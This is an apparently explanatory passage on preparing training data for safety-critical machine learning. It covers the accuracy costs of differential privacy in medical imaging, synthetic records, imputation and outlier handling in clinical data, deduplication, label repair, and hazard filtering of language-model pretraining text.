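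*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), the first thorough test on patient records, found that privacy protection made predictions much worse. One task was to predict deaths in intensive care from 21,877 stays in MIMIC-III. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a simple linear model scored 0.82 without privacy protection and 0.60 at an ε of 3.54. A neural network fell from 0.79 to 0.53 at an ε of 2.65. On 112,120 chest X-rays, another network fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at an ε of 0.84, making it no better than guessing.

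They also estimated how much each group of training patients helped the linear model make correct predictions. Without privacy protection, the patients who had died helped most, although they were a small minority. With it, their average influence fell from 2.28 to 0.04, and the survivors became the most helpful group. For predictions about Black patients, the most helpful group changed from Black patients to white patients. These estimates varied widely between test patients. Standard fairness measures missed the change in influence because they compare performance between groups, and the private models did badly for everyone.

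*Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) compared three collections: RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million scans; a skin collection of about 10,000 photographs; and a liver collection of 131 CT scans. In the table, the RadImageNet and skin scores are correlations between predicted and true classes, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The liver and tumour scores are Dice coefficients as percentages.

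| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver outline | Liver tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |
| 1 billion or more | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |

At an ε of 8, the model kept about four-fifths of its score for the liver but just over one-tenth of its score for the tumour, which a surgeon most needs to find. The tumour is small and varied, so the scans contain much less evidence about it. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), explains that small collections also need more noise, because training uses each scan more often. The models were not pretrained, which made the task harder.

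Ziller and colleagues tested the ε of a billion shown in the table by simulating a dishonest server that coordinates training between hospitals and tries to reconstruct their images. The server recovered all the images without differential privacy and none with an ε of a billion, so the team calls it negligent to train on sensitive data without differential privacy. A little noise is sensible protection against this attack, but an ε of a billion gives no useful mathematical guarantee, and better attacks may succeed in future.

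In the studies Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, models generally stayed clinically useful at an ε of about 10, especially in imaging, but often lost substantial accuracy at about 1. One exception was a study of skin photographs, in which accuracy fell from 69 percent to 61 percent at an ε of 10 and to about 43 percent at an ε of 3.

### Why pretrained models lose less

A pretrained model has already learned from other data, so it needs smaller corrections from the private data, and possibly fewer of them. Clipping affects smaller corrections less. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, pretrained a network on public chest X-rays and then trained it privately on 153,502 more from a German hospital. Its score fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at an ε of 7.89 and to 0.831 at an ε of 0.29.

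The choice of pretraining data makes a large difference. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The table gives average scores, and its last column gives the worst result among men, women and three age bands.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε of at most 1 | Worst subgroup, ε of at most 1 |
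|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.639 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| 1.7 billion unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Chest X-rays, with ordinary pretraining | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.782 |

One of the five collections was the set of 112,120 X-rays on which Suriyakumar's network had failed. On that set, pretraining on everyday photographs gave 0.592 and pretraining on X-rays gave 0.737. The two studies used different networks and lists of diseases, but the comparison suggests that Suriyakumar's network failed partly because of its initial weights.

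Network size mattered much less. For the three starting points available in both sizes, switching between a network with 49.5 million adjustable numbers and one with 27.8 million changed the score by 0.017 on average. Adjusting fewer of those numbers can also help, because private training adds noise to each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained numbers fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With X-ray pretraining, it roughly halved the loss at an ε of at most 1 on the two collections tested.

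X-ray pretraining will probably help less with a new diagnosis. The networks pretrained on X-rays had already learned to recognise the five findings the researchers tested, so they began private training as working classifiers. They also used a different learning rate, which may account for some of their lead. When the researchers tested on a mostly intensive-care collection that they had left out of training, the network pretrained on X-rays scored 0.662, slightly below the 0.674 scored by the network pretrained on everyday photographs.

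Pretraining can also shift the privacy risk to other patients. The final model's privacy guarantee covers only the records used in private training, so it does not protect patients whose records were used in ordinary pretraining. Private pretraining protects them too, with an ε of 7.93 in this study, but it lowered the final score by about 0.05.

### Whether subgroup gaps persist

Pretraining reduces the losses in the worst-served groups, but the gaps between groups can still grow. In the 2026 comparison, models usually scored lowest on patients aged 70 or over. With ordinary X-ray pretraining, the gap between the best and worst age bands grew from 0.039 without privacy protection to 0.044 with it. With pretraining on web images, it grew from 0.050 to 0.062. The network that started from random weights had the smallest gap, 0.036, only because it was close to guessing for everyone. A team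 should therefore report the worst group's score as well as the gap.

The number of patients in a group doesn't fully determine how much performance the group loses under private training. In the German hospital's data, patients under 30 were the smallest age group but had the best results, probably because their X-rays are easier to read. The loss was unrelated to the number of examples of each diagnosis, and tended to be larger for diagnoses that were already hard to detect. *Private, fair and accurate* concludes that private training largely did not increase unfairness by age or sex. *A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes another study with a similar result for pretrained models.

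These results are reassuring about broad demographic groups, which usually contain thousands of images, but they are much weaker evidence about a rare form of a disease, which may appear in only a few. The liver tumour example better illustrates the risk in such cases. Few researchers have studied even the broad groups, and Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined fairness under differential privacy. A team using private training should measure the miss rate for each rare condition in its safety requirements, at the ε it intends to use.

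### How a generator makes synthetic records

To make synthetic records, developers fit a generator to the real ones and draw new records from it. A simple generator for tables stores how often each value occurs and how that frequency depends on the values in a few other columns. It draws a patient's age, then a diagnosis likely at that age, then a drug likely with that diagnosis, and so on. Neural generators learn these relationships less explicitly and can also produce images and text.

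A generator can reproduce every common pattern and still miss the danger of a rare combination. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients take a certain drug, and 20 of those also have kidney failure. Half of these 20 suffer serious bleeding, compared with 2 percent of the others on the drug. If the generator makes bleeding depend only on the drug, everyone who takes the drug will have a risk of about 3 percent in the synthetic data. The data will still include patients with kidney failure who take the drug, but a model trained on them will learn that the combination is fairly safe.

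Differential privacy can make small groups vanish or grow in synthetic data. One method adds noise to the counts that the generator uses. At an ε of 0.1, the noise typically changes a count by about 10, which hardly matters for a group of 5,000 patients. But a group of 5 has a 30 percent chance of falling to zero or below, and an 18 percent chance of at least tripling. The noise may also produce combinations of characteristics that no real patient has.

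Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) studied this problem with three private generators in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. Depending on the generator, privacy narrowed or widened the size gap between large and small groups. In both cases, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy on the small groups. Checking the size of a rare group is therefore not enough, because its records may be wrong.

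### The case for and against synthetic data

Synthetic records are convenient because they work with ordinary training software and people can inspect them. A developer can use them to write and test code while waiting for access to real records. If the generator satisfies differential privacy, a hospital can draw as many records as it likes without weakening the guarantee. Synthetic examples can also supplement real ones. Sarkar and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which software that finds terms in medical notes did best when trained on real and synthetic notes together, though combining them also gave it more training data.

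The main objection to synthetic records is that they aren't necessarily private. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested a wide range of generators in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* and found that the synthetic data either failed to prevent attacks that infer facts about real people or lost much of their usefulness. They also found it hard to predict which patterns the synthetic data would preserve, which is a serious drawback for a team that must show its data meet specific requirements.

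Sarkar and colleagues extracted key phrases from each real note and asked the language model GPT-3.5 to write a new note around them. A synthetic note made this way keeps much of one patient's story, which helps to explain why the most useful synthetic notes carried privacy risks similar to those of the originals.

Making the generator private lowers that risk but can greatly reduce accuracy. In one study of synthetic health records that Mohammadi and colleagues list, the performance score fell from 0.80 without privacy to 0.68 at an ε of 10 and 0.66 at an ε of 1. For a safety-critical model, synthetic records are therefore better suited to early development than to replacing real training data. A model trained entirely on them still needs a final test on real patients.

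### What each method guarantees and costs

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves exposed | What it can cost the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or coarsening details | Chosen details are gone, or at least k people share them | The rest of the record, and whether it was in the training data | Exact ages, dates and places, and sometimes whole records of unusual patients |
| Private training | A limit, set by ε and δ, on what the finished model reveals about one record | The original records, to anyone who handles them during training | Accuracy on rare and difficult cases, especially with little data and no pretraining |
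| Synthetic records from an ordinary generator | Nothing mathematical | Any real details the generator reproduces | Rare combinations, in ways that are hard to predict |
| Synthetic records from a private generator | The same kind of limit as private training, for all the records drawn | The original records, to anyone who handles them while fitting the generator | Rare combinations, plus further accuracy lost to noise |

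A hospital that plans to publish a model can combine these methods by removing names before its engineers see the records and then training privately, starting from a network pretrained on similar images. If the model will stay inside the hospital, strict access controls may protect patients well enough without the loss of accuracy that private training causes. Access controls alone are probably the better choice when the data contain only a few dozen examples of the condition the model must not miss.

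## Excluding records and repairing faulty values

A hospital that relies on access controls can keep its records intact for training, but it still has to clean them. Some scans are too blurred to read, some patients never had a blood test, and some labels are wrong. Teams usually handle these problems with automatic rules. Rules that flag strange or incomplete data also flag rare cases, because a loose sensor and a failing heart can both produce a reading that looks wrong.

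### Filters for quality and eligibility

A filter's effect is easiest to see in what it rejects. Suppose a driving data set contains 10,000 images, 500 of them night scenes. A milder version of the blur filter described earlier rejects 5 percent of the day images and 40 percent of the night images. Night scenes then make up 30 percent of the rejects (200 of 675), and their share of the data set falls from 5 percent to 3.2 percent. Comparing the rejects with the whole collection takes minutes. Someone should also look through a random sample of the rejects, because the filter may be removing a subgroup that nobody has labelled.

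A car's detector has to keep working when a frame is blurred, so it needs blurred frames in training. Other systems can reject poor inputs, but people then have to deal with the rejections. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand using a Google model to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. It rejected more than a fifth of the images at the clinics, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

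A model that rejects some images can miss a larger share of cases than its miss rate on accepted images suggests. Suppose it finds 95 percent of the diseased eyes in the images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of all diseased eyes. On its own, it finds only 76 percent of cases. If every rejected patient then sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, the total rises to 96 percent, but if half of them never go, it is 86 percent. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier test on Thai patients, covered 25,326 "gradable" images, so it couldn't measure this effect. A later trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had a better design because it counted ungradable images among the reasons for referral. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team in the clinics also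 began to have eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of having the system refer all of these patients automatically.

Benchmarks for pedestrian detectors can have the same gap. The Caltech Pedestrian benchmark, long a standard test, bases its main score on people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.75-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 35 metres, but a one-metre child is that tall only at 20 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 23 metres to stop, according to the Highway Code, so the score can leave out children whom the car should already have detected. Applying the same cut-off to training labels is worse, because if developers delete a small child's label but keep the image, the detector learns that the child is background. Developers should instead mark the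 area as one to ignore during training, and report the miss rate for small and partly hidden people separately.

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, also picks up raindrops and snowflakes. Filters remove these by deleting isolated points, for example any point with fewer than three neighbours within half a metre. This works well near the car but can delete distant pedestrians. If the laser fires at steps of 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, neighbouring points at 80 metres are about 28 centimetres apart horizontally and 56 centimetres apart vertically. A pedestrian then returns about six points, each with only one neighbour within half a metre, so the filter deletes them all. Widening the search radius with distance reduces the problem, and a team can check for remaining losses by counting how many points the filter removes from inside labelled boxes.

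Teams building medical models often require a minimum amount of data per patient, which favours sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by health, with 1 for a healthy person and 4 for someone whose disease constantly threatens their life. Patients in grade 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in grade 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A model trained only on well-documented patients learns little about healthy people, so it may overestimate risk in a general clinic.

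### Why values are missing

Deleting incomplete records is safe only if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients. Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms:

- Missing completely at random: the gap is pure accident, as when a technician drops a tube of blood.
- Missing at random: the gap depends only on values in the record, as when a clinic tests cholesterol only in patients over 40 and records everyone's age.
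- Missing not at random: the gap depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded, as when doctors weigh only the patients who look overweight.

A team can test whether gaps are completely random by checking whether they are related to the recorded values. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on three widely used data sets and ruled out completely random gaps in all of them. They point out that no test can distinguish "at random" from "not at random", because the evidence is in the missing values, so the team has to ask the people who collected the data. In one of their examples, a car's speedometer readings may be missing because its battery died, because only some models have the sensor, or because the weather affects the sensor. If the weather is the cause, deleting the incomplete records removes data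 collected during storms.

Missing values usually follow a pattern. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. In 91 percent of the columns, they could use the other columns to predict which values were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. This may be partly because surveys skip questions that don't apply to a person, so gaps in hospital records may be less predictable.

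In a hospital, the pattern of missing values often reflects a doctor's judgement, which draws on things the record may not contain, such as how the patient looks. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which the presence of a test was more closely related to the patient's outcome than the result was. In the paper's own analysis of MIMIC-III, patients who died by the eighth day after admission averaged 7.6 test orders on the first day, against 5.7 for the others.

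A missing test can also reflect worse care. Jeanselme and colleagues describe how women with heart failure more often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain. Because guidelines have focused on men, doctors may not order a heart scan for a patient who reports fatigue. A missing scan that suggests good health in a man may therefore mean an overlooked illness in a woman.

Outcomes can be missing too. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared death dates in the health records of people with advanced lung cancer against a more complete source. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the records, 39 percent had their last recorded activity within a month of dying. A team that treats a missing death date as survival would mislabel these patients, as it would those whose death dates MIMIC-IV removes.

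### What filling a gap does

The simplest imputation fills every gap in a column with the mean of the recorded values. Let m be the share of values that are missing and σ² the variance of the recorded ones, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The filled-in values are at distance zero, so

new variance = (1 − m) · σ² + m · 0 = (1 − m)σ².

If 40 percent of a column's values are missing and are filled with the mean of the recorded values, the column's variance falls to 60 percent of the recorded values' variance, and its standard deviation to 77 percent of theirs. If the values are missing completely at random, the column's correlation with any fully recorded measurement also falls to 77 percent of its true value, so the model learns a weaker relationship than the real one.

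Mean imputation does more damage when the gaps are informative. Suppose doctors measure lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, only in the 200 of 1,000 patients they are worried about. The average result is 4, well above normal. Of the 50 patients with a result close to 4, 10 die. Of the 800 untested patients, 16 die. Filling the gaps with the mean gives all 800 a lactate of 4, so the data now show 26 deaths among 850 patients at that level. The apparent risk falls from 20 percent to 3 percent, and a model with no other information will greatly underestimate the danger to a patient whose measured lactate is 4.

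One remedy is to add a missing-value indicator, an extra input that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. In a simple linear model, the measurement then contributes

w · x + b · (indicator),

where x is set to 0 if it is missing. The training procedure chooses both w and b, so it can give untested patients their own level of risk. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, prove that imputation without such information can reduce the best achievable accuracy by up to about 33 percentage points in specially constructed cases, however much data the team has. Their proof concerns models that must make errors at similar rates in different groups. On real data sets, adding indicators consistently gave them a better balance of accuracy and fairness.

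An indicator is only reliable while doctors keep the same testing habits. If the hospital starts testing everyone's lactate on arrival, having a result no longer means that a doctor was worried, and the model will overestimate the risk for healthy patients. A team that uses indicators should therefore ask the hospital to report any change in testing policy.

Multiple imputation uses the patient's other measurements to draw several plausible values for each missing one, which preserves much of the data's natural spread. The usual versions assume that values are missing at random, so they can't recover a doctor's unrecorded suspicion.

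### When similar averages hide unequal results

Jeanselme and colleagues compared imputation methods on 36,296 MIMIC-III patients. Their model used 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict death within the following week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, filling gaps with the overall mean scored 0.745, and filling them with the mean of the patient's ethnic group scored 0.744. Multiple imputation scored 0.736, and adding indicators of which values were missing raised this to 0.785.

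The first two methods had opposite effects on Black patients. The researchers assumed that the hospital could give priority to the 30 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted how often the model left out patients who died. Among those who died, the model missed a smaller share of Black patients than of others with the overall mean, but a larger share with group means. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, no method was best for every group, and indicators widened the gap in overall scores between men and women even though they improved the average.

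Filling in a group's missing values with the group's own mean can be less accurate than using the mean for the whole population. Suppose doctors weigh members of one group only when they look underweight. The recorded weights in that group average 55 kilograms, while the members nobody weighed average 75. If the recorded mean for the whole population is 72, using it puts the estimate off by 3 kilograms, and using the group's mean puts it off by 20.

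Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, identify three ways in which imputation can make a model unfair. One is that the estimates may be less accurate for some groups. Suppose values are missing completely at random within each of two groups, and the team fills every gap with the single value that gives the smallest average squared error. The difference in that error between the groups is then

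|(p₁ − p₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)² + (v₀ − v₁)|,

where p is each group's share of the missing values, μ its mean and v its variance. If 80 percent of the gaps belong to one group, the means are 10 units apart and the variances are equal, the difference is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The fill-in value is 2 units from the larger group's mean and 8 from the smaller group's.

Unfairness can also arise when the deployed system fills in missing values differently from the training software. A hospital may keep the means of its training data private, for example, so another hospital has to calculate its own. The model's developers can prevent this by supplying the fill-in values with the model, if privacy rules allow. Jeong and colleagues also prove that no imputation method guarantees fairness for every later task. A data set cleaned for billing may therefore be unsuitable for predicting strokes. They propose a set of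 decision trees that learn which side of each split to send missing values to, without a separate imputation step.

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, evaluating more than 26,000 models on five data sets about income, credit and heart disease. Filling in missing values rarely reduced accuracy, but it often increased unfairness between groups defined by one trait, such as men and women. It tended to reduce unfairness between groups defined by two traits, such as white men and Black women. A team that groups its patients in only one way could easily reach the wrong conclusion about fairness.

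### Telling a sensor error from an emergency

Outliers are values far from the rest. Guha and colleagues used three common methods to find them. The first flags values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. The second flags values that fall below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the distance between the two (the interquartile range). The third, an isolation forest, flags whole records that take only a few random splits of the data to separate from the others.

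None of these methods can determine whether a value is wrong. If the middle half of a ward's heart rates lie between 70 and 90 beats per minute, the interquartile rule flags everything below 40 or above 120. A rate of 35 or 150 may be the most important number in the record. If a patient's heart rate reaches 150 before a cardiac arrest and software replaces it with the ward's average, as many cleaning tools do, the model learns that a normal rate can precede cardiac arrest. In Guha and colleagues' experiments, replacing outliers with the mean, median or most common value was very likely to reduce accuracy, and when fairness changed, it usually got worse.

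Some values are physically impossible, and clinicians can list the limits for each measurement. A body temperature of 370 degrees, for example, is almost certainly 37.0 without its decimal point. When a value is within the limits, a second sensor often shows whether it is faulty. If the heart monitor shows no beat while a clip on the patient's finger still detects a regular pulse, a wire has probably come loose. Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence, because ice can block two of an aircraft's three sensors at once, and software that follows the majority reading would then reject the working sensor.

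The shape of the signal also helps to distinguish sensor errors from real events. Broken sensors often repeat one value exactly, jump to the end of their range or return to normal in a single step. These signs aren't conclusive, because a heart can stop just as suddenly. For old records, a reviewer can look at what staff did next. If they gave a drug or started resuscitation, the reading was probably real. A deployed system doesn't have this later information, so training data cleaned with it will contain fewer sensor errors than the live data. The team should keep some confirmed errors in the training data, correctly labelled, so that the model learns to handle them.

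After judging a value, a team can keep, cap or remove it. Capping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit, so if the limit is 150, a heart rate of 190 becomes 150. This stops a few huge numbers from dominating training and still shows that the rate was high. It also makes all rates above 150 look the same, which is acceptable only if they call for the same response. Removing a value creates a gap with all the problems of other missing values, so the team should record why it removed the value.

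### Removing duplicates

Duplicates distort both training and testing. A record that appears five times counts five times in training. If copies of one patient's scan fall into both the training and the verification data, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Suppose a fifth of the tumours in the verification data also appear in the training data, and the model finds all of these but misses 20 percent of the others. Its measured miss rate is 16 percent, although it misses 20 percent of tumours in new patients. Teams should therefore put all of a patient's records, or all frames from one drive, on the same side of the split.

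De-identification makes duplicates harder to recognise because different patients can end up with identical records. After a hospital removes names and coarsens ages, 40 healthy women in their thirties may have identical records, and so may two women in their thirties with heart failure. Software that deletes repeated rows keeps one record from each group, which raises the apparent rate of heart failure among these women from about 5 percent to 50 percent. The hospital should remove true duplicates while it can still see patient identifiers. Anyone who receives the data later should keep identical rows unless the hospital confirms that they are copies.

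Near-duplicates need more care, both in driving video and in the web text used to train language models. Consecutive frames of an empty motorway add little, but frames of a child stepping out from behind a van may differ by only a few pixels, and those pixels matter most. Software that compares whole images could delete all but one of these frames. A safer rule is to compare the labelled objects too, and keep any frame in which a person appears, disappears or moves into the car's path. The verification report should still count 12 frames of one child stepping out as evidence about one event.

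### Correcting labels automatically

Label-repair software trains a model and finds records where the model confidently predicts a different label from the given one. Guha and colleagues used cleanlab, a library that estimates how often each true label is recorded as another, and switched every label it flagged. Accuracy improved in most cases. The gap between groups in the share of real cases found usually shrank, but the gap in the share of alarms that were correct usually grew. Nobody had verified the labels in these data sets, so the researchers couldn't check how many switches were right.

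An unusual case can look like a wrong label. A repair model could make this mistake if it relied on chest drains, as the earlier collapsed-lung model did. Suppose 1,000 X-rays are labelled "collapsed lung", 200 of them from untreated patients without a drain, and the repair model confidently classifies 60 of those 200 as normal. Switching their labels changes only 6 percent of the positive cases but removes 30 percent of the untreated ones, and the next model learns to classify these dangerous X-rays as normal. If the same software also relabels the verification data, the measured miss rate may even improve.

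For a safety-critical model, the software should produce a list for experts to review, starting with proposed changes from a dangerous condition to a harmless one. The experts should review the verification labels without seeing any model's output. If there are too many flagged records to review, they can check a random sample from each subgroup to estimate how often the software is right.

Some teams go further and discard the records that contribute least to a model's accuracy. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) tested methods that score each record's contribution. Discarding the lowest-scoring 20 percent made the balance between classes worse in most of the nine data sets. In one set of climate simulations, 91.3 percent had run successfully, and two of the methods gave lower scores to the rare failures. This makes sense because rare cases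 add little to overall accuracy, but an engineer would want to keep the failures. The scores also depended on how the researchers had filled in missing values, even for records with no gaps, so a low score is a poor reason to delete a record.

### The order of steps, stress tests and decision rules

Cleaning steps that are harmless alone can do damage in combination. Filling a column's gaps with its mean, for example, shrinks the standard deviation. If 40 percent of the values were missing, a filter set at 3 standard deviations then cuts at 2.3 of the original standard deviations. For values that follow a bell curve, it flags about 2 percent of the real measurements instead of 0.3 percent. A team should therefore look for outliers before filling gaps. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) reports that the order of steps can also affect fairness. In one of its data sets,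 adjusting the data for fairness before removing duplicates and suspicious records gave a less fair model than adjusting it afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues measured how badly cleaning can fail, using software that searches for the pattern of errors in the training data that harms a model most. On most of their data sets, removing less than 10 percent of the values in one column lowered the score by more than 0.05 with most cleaning methods, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Wrong labels and missing groups of records did more damage. On a data set about staff resignations, errors in a quarter of the rows lowered the score below 0.45 with every cleaning method, which is worse than guessing.

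Uncertainty estimates also failed. One method should have produced ranges that contain the true answer at least 95 percent of the time, and it did so on clean data. After the software removed about a fifth of one column, the ranges contained the true answer 89 percent of the time, even though the method was designed to handle missing values.

These are worst cases by design, and ordinary errors will rarely do as much damage. But ordinary errors can also be systematic, as when a sensor fails only in the cold. A team can run a similar test without the software by deleting a measurement from one subgroup, running the whole pipeline, and seeing whether its checks detect the damage.

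| Situation | Usual choice | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poor-quality input | Keep it, unless the deployed system will refuse such inputs and someone will handle the refusals | One condition is much more common among the rejects than in the whole collection |
| Incomplete record | Keep it, unless the gaps are clearly accidental and few | Serious outcomes are more or less common among deleted records than among the rest |
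| Test that nobody ordered | Add a missing-value indicator | Errors increase after the hospital changes its testing policy |
| Value lost by accident | Estimate it from the patient's other measurements | A spike appears at one value, or two imputation methods give opposite subgroup gaps |
| Impossible reading | Treat it as missing and record the reason | Removed readings cluster just before emergencies |
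| Extreme but possible reading | Keep it, or cap it if all values beyond the limit need the same response | The miss rate rises among the most severe cases |
| Exact copy | Remove it using the original identifiers, before splitting the data | The rate of disease changes sharply after removal |
| Near-identical frames | Keep any frame in which a labelled person's situation changes | Short, sudden events become rarer |
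| Suspected wrong label | Ask an expert who can't see the model's answer | Most changes go from "dangerous" to "harmless", or fall in one subgroup |

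## Filtering the text that language models learn from

Developers of language models also clean their data with automatic rules, but they apply them to far more text than anyone could check. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in hundreds of millions of documents, most of them web pages. Before this stage, software discards pages that look duplicated, badly written, offensive or dangerous. This filtering also affects any clinical assistant that a hospital builds on the model.

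### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter is a word list. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words that had been compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the discarded pages and found that the list removed a larger share of text by and about minority groups than of other text. The list included the word "sex", so it could also remove a clinical trial report that gave each patient's age and sex.

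A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by its resemblance to text its developers consider good, such as textbooks. Filtering pages by these scores can strongly affect what a language model knows about medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, first trained models on FineWeb, a general collection of web pages. Even the largest did poorly on the relevant tests, so the researchers switched to FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the same source, to give the models enough biomedical text. They observed this in early experiments, not in a controlled comparison. A filter that favours textbook medicine may reduce the share of informal posts in which people describe their own symptoms, and a clinical assistant has to understand those posts too.

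Which text counts as high quality also depends on how developers measure quality. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a web collection called DCLM, whose makers had tuned it heavily on a few standard tests. Adding other text lowered the models' scores on some of those tests, and the researchers suggest that this tuning may be part of the reason. Text selected this way may therefore not be the best for a hospital's own task.

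A hazard classifier scores documents by how likely they are to contain dangerous material, such as information about biological weapons. Developers often combine several filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details, and says that filters for individual harms will follow. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety methods, points out that anyone who filters a public text collection also influences the models that others train on it, perhaps without those developers knowing.

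### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which software removes it. Let h be the share of documents that are hazardous, r the filter's recall (the share of hazardous documents it removes) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless documents it removes). Then

share of all documents removed = h · r + (1 − h) · f.

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter removes 95 percent of hazardous documents and 2 percent of harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 documents, it would remove about 21, of which only about 1 is hazardous. In a collection of 400 million documents, it would discard about 8 million harmless documents and still miss 20,000 hazardous ones.

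A higher threshold removes fewer hazardous and harmless documents. If recall fell to 70 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, the filter would discard only 400,000 harmless documents but miss 120,000 hazardous ones.

The harmless documents that a filter removes tend to be about subjects close to the dangerous one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 documents are harmless texts about biology or medicine, and that the filter removes 20 harmless documents, 10 of them from this group. The filter then deletes half of the harmless biomedical text. Developers should therefore count false positives by subject.

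### Removing knowledge of biology and weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics, and kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms. A weaker version sent these documents to a classifier and kept the ones the classifier approved.

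The word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set of papers and rewritten papers, but only 58 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. These figures imply that it flagged about half of the harmless documents in the test, most of which were about general biology. In ordinary web text, where hazardous documents are far rarer, a much smaller share of the flagged documents would be hazardous.

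The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, replacing the removed text so that every model trained on the same amount. Training had a main stage and a shorter final stage with more scientific text. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used expert-written questions as a harmless stand-in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25% on either version of the questions.

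| Filter | Documents removed, main and final stage | Stand-in questions, multiple choice | Stand-in questions, each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list in both stages | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with a classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half their advantage over guessing. Part of that advantage may come from skill at spotting likely answers rather than knowledge of biology.

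The general scores barely fell, but they don't show whether the filter damaged related medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tracked school and college biology separately, but left virology out of that measure because it overlapped too much with the stand-in questions. A hospital would most expect to lose harmless knowledge in virology, so that subject would need its own test, for example on diagnosing and treating viral infections.

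The share removed also depends heavily on the threshold. The weaker filter removed documents that its classifier scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 5 percent of the final-stage documents. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed 2 percent of the final-stage documents and less than 1 percent of the main-stage documents.

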